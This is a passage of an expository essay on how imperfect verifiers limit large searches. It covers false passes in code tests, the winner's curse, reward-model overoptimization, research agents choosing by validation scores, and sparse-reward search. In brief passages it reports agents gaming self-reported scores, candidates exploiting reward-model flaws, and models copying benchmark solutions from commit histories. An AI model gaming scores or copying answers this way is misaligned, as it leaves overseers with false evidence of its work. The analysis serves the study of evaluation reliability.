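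More attempts can make things worse even though the formula does not contain N, because the formula applies to one problem and these results are averages over many problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a searcher has 100 problems, half with a success rate of 50% per attempt and half with 0.1%, and a verifier with s = 1 and f = 1%. The searcher stops working on a problem once a candidate passes.

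| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Score if a wrong program costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 22 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 2.4 | 37 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 5.2 | 29 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 30.9 | −71 |

The searcher solves nearly all the easy problems within a few attempts. After that, almost every candidate that passes the check is a wrong answer to a hard problem, so the searcher should be more suspicious of a candidate that passed after a hundred failures than of one that passed straight away.

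Using the same programs, Iyengar found that the share of *wrong* programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the main result because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that were wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right (p). If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct.

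A likely explanation is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of language models as verifiers, is consistent with this. It reports that, on reasoning problems in ordinary language, both a weak and a strong verifier accepted more than half of the wrong answers from the strongest model tested. Searches that use strong models on very hard problems may therefore accept mostly wrong candidates, because p is low and f may be high. With p at 1% and f at 31%, only 3% of accepted candidates would be correct. The 31% is itself uncertain, since it comes from the few easy tasks that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong.

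### Stricter checks and repeated checks

Many verifiers give a graded score, which the searcher turns into a yes or no by setting a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both s and f. The ROC curve shows s for every possible value of f. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given problem, this curve and p together determine how accuracy grows with the number of attempts.

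As the searcher raises the threshold and makes more attempts to compensate, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the ratio s/f at the strictest thresholds. When p is 1%, the limit is 50% for a ratio of 100 and 91% for a ratio of 1,000. The limit is 100% if some correct candidates score higher than any wrong candidate can, because the searcher can then set a threshold that only correct ones reach.

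The gains from the first few attempts depend on the other end of the curve, where the threshold is lenient and the verifier only has to reject the worst candidates. A verifier may do this well and still fail to distinguish a correct candidate from a very good imitation. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, a small model answered a grade-school maths problem, and several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with up to three attempts and then diverged. They prove that early results are usually compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy. So a laboratory that has seen good gains from ten attempts has little reason to expect them to continue to ten thousand, unless it has also measured how its verifier performs at strict thresholds.

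*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) also derives a plateau, and summarises the verifier's quality by the difference s − f. That difference can be misleading on its own when solutions are rare. In this section's first example it is 0.99, yet half the accepted candidates are wrong.

Checking each candidate several times helps if the mistakes are independent. If a verifier errs 20% of the time on correct and wrong candidates alike, a majority vote over nine independent checks errs 2% of the time. But language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight of them on 500 competition maths problems, assigning each check to a random judge. A single check accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones, while a majority of nine accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers than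 for correct ones, so s/f got slightly worse despite nine times as many checks. A third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, it added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. A searcher therefore can't decide in advance how much of the budget to use for repeated checks. Iyengar's pilot-based planner came within 0.1 points of the best split of the budget on both sets. Always using nine checks lost 1.7 points on the maths problems and 3.8 on GPQA, when the checks are counted against the budget.

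### How tests compare with human review

Outside benchmarks, a correct program usually has to do more than produce the right output. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

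The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those four got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took, so these submissions still had some value.

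How well the tests worked as a verifier here depends on what counts as correct. Three of the four passing submissions did what the issue asked for, but none was ready to merge. Formatting problems were about as common among submissions that passed the tests (75%) as among those that failed (73%). If a check accepts good and bad candidates equally often, s = f and the formula gives p, the same chance as with no check. Running more attempts against those tests would produce more working code but do little to improve its formatting. The sample is tiny, the agent is now old, and both projects have unusually high standards, as METR acknowledges.

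OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. An automated review with a final human judgment found such lax tests in 4.1% of tasks, while a panel of engineers found them in 9.4%. Both closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed flaws that the filter overlooked.

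These percentages are shares of tasks, not values of f. Most wrong fixes of a certain kind may pass on a task with lax tests, while none pass on the next task. A searcher with one problem to solve therefore can't rely much on a low average f.

Some passes on these benchmarks also came from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied fix is fine if the aim is to repair the software, but an unsolved research problem has no solution to copy, so these passes are not evidence of how well a search would do on one.

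### Verifiers that make no false passes

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it works as intended, f is zero, and an accepted proof is correct even if only one candidate in a billion is. Stroebl and colleagues accept that such verifiers escape the cap. The same goes for checking a sudoku solution, or checking a factorization by multiplying the two primes. But a proof checker does not confirm that the formal statement means what the searcher wanted to prove. If somebody translated the problem wrongly, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass, and generating more proofs won't reveal the mistake.

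A verifier that passes some wrong candidates can still serve as a fast first filter in a cascade. In the first example, an expert would need to read only about two accepted candidates to find a correct one. This works less well as solutions become rarer. If one candidate in a million is correct and f is still 1%, the expert has to read about 10,000 false passes for each correct candidate.

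## Noisy scores and the best of many candidates

When a verifier gives a graded score, such as a training method's test accuracy or how tightly a drug compound binds to its target, the searcher usually keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Because every score contains some error, that candidate is often not the best one. Its true quality depends on how many candidates there were and how closely their scores match their quality.

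### The expected quality of the winner

Suppose the candidates' true quality, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A searcher who could see true quality and took the best of N candidates would get an average quality of m(N), which is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. m(N) keeps growing with N, but very slowly. For large N, it grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of N.

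In practice, a searcher sees only the scores. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true quality, which is 1 if the score follows quality perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. If scores, quality and errors are all normally distributed, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality of ρz. The top score among N candidates is m(N) standard deviations above average, so the winner's expected quality is ρ × m(N).

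| Candidates | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 |

Choosing the best of a hundred candidates with the accurate check gives a better result (2.26) than choosing the best of ten thousand with the poor one (1.93). Reaching 2.26 with the poor check would take about 180,000 candidates. So even if generating candidates took no resources, the accurate check would be the better choice unless it took more than about 1,800 times as many resources per use as the poor one.

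Improving the check also helps more as the search grows. With 100 candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as having five times as many candidates, and with 10,000 it helps as much as having thirty times as many.

These figures assume that the candidates are independent and that the score ranks the best candidates as accurately as it ranks the rest. The second assumption often fails. If all the good models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, the benchmark's scores may correlate well with quality across all models but still be useless for choosing among the top ten.

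### Screening more compounds with worse tests

Drug companies have run very large searches of this kind for decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as the tools became far more efficient. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Automated screening later made it ten times cheaper to test a collection of compounds against a target.

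In Scannell and Bosley's model, each compound has a score on a cheap test and a result on a definitive one, ultimately the regulator's decision. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation ρ is the cheap test's "predictive validity". The company screens many compounds and develops only those with the highest scores. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the developed compounds would succeed if one in 100 of all compounds were good enough, and if one in 100,000 were.

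Over much of the range examined, raising ρ by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many compounds. A drop of 0.1 in ρ could therefore cancel a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, gain in screening capacity. When ρ was very low, screening more compounds hardly helped.

Adding more tests did not easily make up for poor ones. In one comparison, a tenth of the compounds were good enough and each test passed the top tenth. With a single test at ρ = 0.9, the company had to screen 14 compounds for each success. With three tests at ρ = 0.6, it had to screen 70, and a smaller share of the compounds it developed were successes. A second test can even lower that share if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the final result.

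A company could easily overlook a loss of this size. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 in ρ small or impossible to know, whereas everybody notices a tenfold increase in throughput. Companies also rarely measure ρ against the regulator's decision, because only compounds that pass every earlier test reach it.

In the model, a modest fall in validity could account for much of the rise in costs. Scannell and Bosley did not measure such a fall, but they hypothesize that it happened because research moves away from diseases with good tests. When a disease has a test that predicts well, the test leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to keep working on that disease, so research moves on to diseases with worse tests.

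### The winner's curse

The winner's score is also too high on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose a laboratory compares training methods whose true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It tests each one on 500 fresh questions, which adds a random error of about 2 points. The top-scoring method out of 100 will score 77.1% on average, but its true accuracy will average only 73.5%. With 10,000 methods, the top score will average 80.9%, and that method's true accuracy will average 75.4%. The overstatement grows from 3.5 points to 5.4 because a larger search selects for larger random errors as well as better methods. If every method had a true accuracy of 70%, the top score out of 100 would still be about 75%.

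When the score is true quality plus independent normal error, a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead over the average is real. In this example, the errors vary as much as the true differences do, so ρ is 0.71 and half the lead is real. At ρ = 0.9 the fraction is 81%, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 25%. A searcher who knows ρ can correct for the winner's curse without more testing by multiplying the lead by ρ². This does not change which candidate wins, but it can change what the laboratory does next. If switching methods is worthwhile only for a gain of 5 points, the laboratory should not switch to a method that leads by 7.1 points on this test, because only half of that lead is real.

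With normal errors, the winner's curse makes the winner look better than it is, but its true quality still rises with N.

### Rare but very large errors

That can change if large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose scores are perfectly accurate, except that one candidate in a thousand gets a score of 10, far above any accurate score, because of a bug in its evaluation code. These bugs are unrelated to quality. The correlation between score and quality across all candidates is still 0.95.

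| Candidates | ρ × m(N) | Winner's actual expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.67 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates, probably none has a score inflated by a bug. With 10,000, about ten do, and the winner is nearly always one of them, so it is no better than a random candidate. Measuring a high correlation between score and quality on a few hundred candidates would not reveal this problem.

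The same thing happens more gradually with any error distribution that has much heavier tails than the distribution of quality. As N grows, the top score increasingly comes from an extreme error, and the winner's expected quality falls back towards the average. If quality has the heavier tails, so that a few ideas are many times better than the rest and the errors are modest, a very high score almost certainly belongs to one of those ideas, and a large search works better than the normal formula predicts. So a laboratory needs to know how large its rare errors are compared with its rare successes, which can't be determined from a correlation alone.

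An absurdly high score is easy to notice, so somebody can look at the winner's code, find the bug and move on to the next candidate. An error is harder to catch when it produces a high but plausible score.

### Candidates that exploit a flaw in the score

The errors so far were accidents unrelated to the candidates' content. A score may also have a systematic flaw that favors certain candidates. If a reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, a padded answer will get a high score every time, so repeating the check won't help. This can happen even if the proposer has no information about the flaw, because some of its thousands of answers will be very long, and picking the highest score will tend to pick one of those. A proposer that adjusts to its scores may produce such an answer in fewer attempts.

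Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with language models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the large reward model gave that answer's "true" score.

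As n grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gain over a random answer followed d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

The gain declines slowly after its peak. Suppose it peaks at 100 answers, where d is 1.9. At 10,000 answers, d is 2.9 and about three quarters of the peak gain remains. The gain disappears only at about five million answers. A searcher who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses little quality but wastes the resources used on the extra answers.

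Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, because the expected true score would then always rise with the measured score. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the small reward models were trained on, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. The true score fell less with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models were barely better than chance.

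When Gao and colleagues replaced a proposer of 1.2 billion parameters with a more capable one of 6 billion, the gap between measured and true scores stayed almost the same. But they tried only these two sizes and considered both models too weak to actively manipulate a score, so the result offers little reassurance about current systems. The experiment also does not account for any disagreement between the large reward model and real people.

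Training the writer on the small model's scores, instead of just picking among its answers, again made the true score rise and then fall, this time following d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That evidence comes from how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to reference answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only cause.

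### What research agents lose by trusting validation scores

Machine-learning engineers have the same problem when they choose among programs by their scores on validation data, which is held out from training. MLE-bench is a benchmark of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. For each competition, an AI agent writes and runs many programs and submits one, which wins a medal if it does well enough against the human entries on a hidden test.

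Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents for 24 hours per task on 22 of these competitions. Each agent submitted the program with the highest validation score. The best configuration in their main comparison won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. They also tracked the medal rate of AIDE, an earlier leading agent, over time. The rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

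To measure the loss, they picked each agent's final program by its hidden test score instead, which no real competitor could do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. The agents had often found a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one.

Toledo and colleagues then also used the test scores to guide the whole search. This did not further improve results for the two agents that explored more widely, so their loss came from the final choice. Agents that always tried to improve their current top scorer gained 15 to 17 points in total, more than 60% of which came from the final choice. But these figures overstate what a better validation score could recover, because picking the highest test score also favors programs that scored well on the test by luck.

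*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers at Meta, attributes most of the loss to inconsistent scoring. In the earlier setup, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. A program could get ahead because of an easy split or a bug that gave it a perfect score, and the agent would then build on that program. Agents could also game the scores they reported.

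In the new setup, the researchers fixed the data split in advance. Agents trained on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents never saw, and the last 10% was used only for the final choice. When all candidates are scored on the same examples, an unusually easy set raises every score but has little effect on the ranking.

On 30 competitions, agents that scored themselves reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 among the human entries after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. Agents with the fixed, hidden scoring reached 71.8 and 76.0. (The paper reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these figures imply.) Two more days of search improved results only with the fixed, hidden scoring. Choosing by the hidden test would have added only about 4 more points.

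This comparison changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the fixed split from that of hiding the labels. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues did test the effect of the last 10% separately, and found that choosing the final program by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on that untouched data. They conclude that the agents were not memorising the validation data, but warn that memorisation could become a problem with more compute. Their searches were also small by the standards of this section. They estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier tasks.

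### Retesting finalists, repeated runs and held-out tests

If errors are independent from one check to the next, averaging k checks of the same candidate raises the correlation from ρ to ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ²). When a single check has a ρ of 0.5, the average of ten has a ρ of 0.88. But the searcher can then check fewer candidates with the same number of checks. The table compares ways of spending about 10,000 checks under the normal assumptions.

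| Plan | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates, one check each | 1.93 |
| 1,000 candidates, ten checks each | 2.84 |
| 100 candidates, 100 checks each | 2.47 |
| 5,000 candidates, one check each, then 100 fresh checks for each of the top 50 | about 3.3 |

Checking a tenth as many candidates ten times each improves the result by almost half and requires generating 9,000 fewer candidates. Retesting only the finalists, a kind of cascade, works even better, but it takes longer because the retests can't begin until the first checks have finished.

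The retest has to use fresh data, because a program that did well because it suited one set of questions will do well on those questions again. In training runs, some of the error comes from random starting values and the order of the data, so the laboratory has to repeat the whole run, which takes as much compute as the first.

As a simple retest, Toledo and colleagues submitted the three programs with the highest validation scores and counted only the best result, which improved results by about 10%. This requires using the real test three times instead of once, which is easy on Kaggle but expensive if the test is a clinical trial or a large training run.

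A *held-out test*, made of questions not used in the search, gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality only if the searcher doesn't use it to choose the winner. If five equally good finalists each answer 500 new questions, the best score will be more than 2 points too high on average, so an unbiased estimate for the winner requires another set of questions. A more precise test also needs many more questions, since cutting the random error from 2 points to half a point takes sixteen times as many, or 8,000.

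Data held out for testing also can't be used for training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled data for their two hidden sets and did not retrain the winning program on all the labelled data. The untouched set added little to their final choice, so it served mainly to show that they could trust the other hidden set. It would be more useful in a search through thousands of candidates on the same data.

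Neither repeated runs nor fresh data can correct a fault in the scoring rule. A reward model that favours padded answers will favour them on any set of prompts. The searcher has to check the finalists another way, such as by having a person read them, or repair the scoring rule during the search. For a writer trained on a reward model's scores, Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced stages adds βd log k to the final true score. Going from ten stages to a hundred therefore adds only as much as going from one to ten, and each stage needs a new batch of human judgements.

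## Search when almost every candidate scores zero

Even a noisy score lets a searcher rank the failed candidates and build on the better ones, but many checks only show whether a candidate passes. A proof is either valid or not, and a combination either opens the safe or doesn't. A *sparse signal* is a score that is the same, usually zero, for almost every candidate. With a sparse signal, failures give the searcher little help in choosing what to try next.

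### A needle in a haystack

The extreme case is the needle-in-a-haystack function. Each candidate is a string of n bits (zeros and ones). One string, the needle, scores 1 and all others score 0. The searcher can identify the needle only by checking strings.

*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys how many checks such problems need. For the needle, no method does better than checking strings in random order without repeats, which takes (2^n + 1)/2 checks on average. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 strings, so the average is about 524,000. Guessing at random without recording earlier guesses takes about twice as many.

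Trying to improve on earlier candidates does not help, because all failed strings score the same. As *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out, hill climbing (making small changes and keeping those that raise the score) and evolutionary algorithms (breeding new candidates from the best old ones) must therefore also take expected time that grows exponentially with n.

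The work divides perfectly among parallel workers. A failed check eliminates one string and gives no hint about the rest, so no worker has to wait for another's results. A thousand workers can each take a thousandth of the strings and finish about a thousand times sooner. Doerr notes that for most problems, a searcher who can use earlier results needs far fewer checks than one who has to choose every candidate in advance, but for the needle problem both need the same number.

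Adding workers does not reduce the total work, and each extra bit doubles it. A thousand times as many workers can search only about ten more bits in the same time. With 100 bits, even if the search divided perfectly among a million workers who each checked a billion strings a second, it would take about 20 million years on average.

The amount of work each check takes also matters more here than in other searches. When scores are informative, a searcher can respond to laborious checks by making fewer of them and thinking harder about each result. That option disappears if almost every candidate scores zero, because the number of checks is then fixed. Writing down a string takes almost no work, so the total work of the search is proportional to the work per check.

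| Length of string | Average cost at $0.000001 per check | At $0.01 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $0.52 | $5,200 | $5.2 million |
| 30 bits | $537 | $5.4 million | $5.4 billion |
| 40 bits | $550,000 | $5.5 billion | $5.5 trillion |

The search is shorter if there are several needles. With m of them among N strings, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives an average of (N + 1)/(m + 1) checks. For 20-bit strings, that is about 10,500 checks with 99 needles, compared with 524,000 with one. A laboratory that would accept any of a hundred improvements therefore has a much easier search than one that needs a particular answer.

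A more informative score helps far more. Suppose the score is the number of bits that match the target string. The searcher can change one bit at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and find a 20-bit target in at most 21 checks. Doerr reports that a long target of n bits can take even fewer checks, on the order of n/log n, and that the searcher can pick almost all of the strings to check at random in advance. Those checks are therefore easy to run in parallel.

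Other informative scores lead to short searches that are hard to divide among workers. Suppose the score counts only the correct bits before the first mistake in a string of n bits. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) covers search methods that treat all positions, and both values of a bit, alike. These methods need on the order of n² checks, and adding workers speeds them up proportionally only up to about n workers. Beyond that, extra workers help less because the searcher mostly has to get one bit right before learning about the next.

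Real problems are rarely pure needle-in-a-haystack searches, because searchers usually know something about the problem besides the scores. Doerr's model leaves out this knowledge and doesn't count the computation done between checks. A language model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts already avoids nearly all the texts it could have written. But if its failures don't inform later attempts, only a better model or a more informative check will reduce the number of attempts needed.

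### What intermediate checks buy

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the searcher gets each step right half the time. If the only check comes at the end, a full attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. The searcher then needs 1,024 full attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If a check follows every step, the searcher repeats each step until it passes, which takes an average of two tries per step, or 20 for the whole solution.

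| A check follows every | Average number of checks | Average number of steps written |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 5 steps | 64 | 320 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 40 |
| 1 step | 20 | 20 |

A single extra check, halfway through, provides most of the saving. Even if writing steps took no work, checking every step would be worthwhile unless each check took more than about 51 times as much work as a final check. The advantage also grows as the steps get harder. If each step succeeds only 10% of the time, the searcher needs ten billion full attempts when checking only at the end, but 100 single-step attempts when checking after each step.

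Intermediate checks also make better use of parallel workers. With ten workers trying each step at once, at least one gets it right 99.9% of the time, so ten rounds, or 100 single-step attempts in total, give a 99% chance of a complete solution. Without intermediate checks, reaching a 99% chance takes about 4,700 full attempts, although they can all run at the same time.

The intermediate checks can be imperfect if a reliable final check remains. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each guess at a step has a 50% chance of being correct, and each intermediate check accepts all correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. All ten accepted steps are then correct 39% of the time. If the searcher starts again whenever the final check fails, success takes about 47 single-step attempts and 2.6 final checks on average. The average would be 20 attempts with perfect intermediate checks and 10,240 with only the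 final check.

The searcher needs some way to recognise a correct step before the solution is complete. A programming project that takes months may have a final test that runs in seconds but no reliable way to check the design decisions made in the first week. Such a project counts as easy to verify, yet searching through complete attempts at it could be hopeless.

### How learning helps evolution find a needle

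In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed how partial solutions can gain value even when only a complete one passes the check. They simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. An organism gains a reproductive advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. A separate gene for each connection fixes it as present, fixes it as absent, or leaves it open. During its life, the organism tries random settings of its open connections and stops if it finds the right combination.

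*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a setup with 1,000 organisms in each generation, each of which can make up to 1,000 trials. At the start, half the genes are open, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Organisms that succeed earlier in life are more likely to become parents.

About three organisms in a thousand start with no wrong genes, and only those can succeed. One with ten open connections needs 1,024 trials on average, while one with five needs 32. An organism with more genes already right therefore tends to succeed sooner and leave more offspring, so evolution can improve the genes gradually. In the simulation, the wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Even if an organism had been born with all 20 genes right, mating would probably have broken up the combination.

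Learning reduced the number of organisms needed in this simulation, but probably not the number of trials. Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that blind evolution would need. But a single generation can make up to a million trials, about as many as there are combinations. Learning helps mainly because trying a new setting takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. Hinton and Nowlan note that an organism has to recognise when it has found the right combination. They call the example extreme and unrealistic, and say that the effect matters little if natural evolution already has gradual paths to follow.

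Houghton's own simulation replaces learning with cooperation. Organisms form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if at least one member has the right gene for each of the 20 properties. When 30% of genes are right at the start, a single organism has all 20 about once in 30 billion cases, while a group covers all 20 about once in 250. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly to 16, then slowly towards 20. Pooling partial solutions can make a hopeless search easy, provided the parts fit together. Houghton describes the model as simple to the point of caricature.

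### Returning to promising positions

The 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a well-known example of sparse signals in AI research, because the player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, scored zero after 200 million frames of play. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard learning methods scored no more than 2,500 points even with up to 22 billion frames.

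Researchers had tried rewarding programs for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the best of these methods averaged about 11,500 points. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two problems. A program could use up the novelty reward along a promising route, wander off, and have no reason to return. It also kept taking random actions to explore, so it often failed to get back to a distant position it had already reached. A program that makes a mistake on 1% of its actions completes a 300-action route only 5% of the time.

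Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new situation it finds to the archive. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and counts matching images as one situation. The archive works much like the checks in the ten-step example, because the program does not have to repeat its early successes by luck.

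Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points. When the researchers defined situations by the character's position, room, level and keys instead of by the shrunken screens, it averaged 666,474. The method relied on restoring the game to an exact earlier state during training, which is often possible in a software experiment but not in a clinical trial. A second stage then trained a network to play reliably when the game was less predictable. The method also archives every new situation as potentially useful, which works less well if there are endless new situations that lead nowhere.

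### Which added rewards are safe

Another remedy for sparse rewards is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress along the way. The learner may then pursue the added rewards instead of the goal. Suppose a robot gets one point for every metre it moves towards a door and loses nothing for moving away. It can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by going through the door.

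*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added rewards avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the door. A move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The robot gains a point for stepping one metre closer and loses it for stepping back, so going back and forth earns nothing.

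The extra rewards along a path add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the potentials in between cancel. If all paths end at the same potential, every path from a given start gets the same total extra reward, so the best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, stays the same. If rewards are multiplied by γ for each step of delay, the extra reward for each step has to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terms cancel in the same way.

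Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, traces an earlier form of the first result to Porteus in 1975 and notes that the converse depends on an assumption about how actions can lead from one state to another.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that the learner will find it sooner. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or subgoals could greatly reduce learning time, but a potential that is high in a dead end will attract the learner there for a while. Partial scores in a parallel search have a similar limitation. They cannot make a wrong candidate pass an unchanged final check, but they can lead the searcher to discard good unfinished candidates, as happened in Yu and colleagues'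 guided search.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of AI systems on problems where almost every attempt scores zero but the check is very reliable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered especially interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker.

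Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget, and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at that rate to be roughly $10,000. Checking the proofs required no referee, so nearly all of that money paid for failed attempts.

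Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more conjectures, for a total of five, and the cost of all attempts rose to more than $220,000. Its success rate varied widely between problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

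Those failures are weak evidence about any single problem, because each problem was attempted only two to five times. If Astra had a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The final verdict is also the same for a proof with one missing step and an attempt that made no progress, so four models that all scored zero may differ greatly in ability.

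The models could run Lean as they worked, which gave them a reliable check on individual steps. But Lean can confirm only that a lemma (an intermediate result) is true, not that it will help to prove the conjecture. In the ten-step example, a passed check put the searcher a tenth of the way to a solution, whereas a model can prove a hundred lemmas and be no closer. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

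Some candidates that score zero may also contain correct mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model that found such an argument could easily run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

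More of the problems were solvable than this first run suggested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. OpenAI released many of these solutions that month, in a set of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, but not failed attempts by outsiders, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate or a cost per solution.

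### Progress that a pass/fail verdict misses

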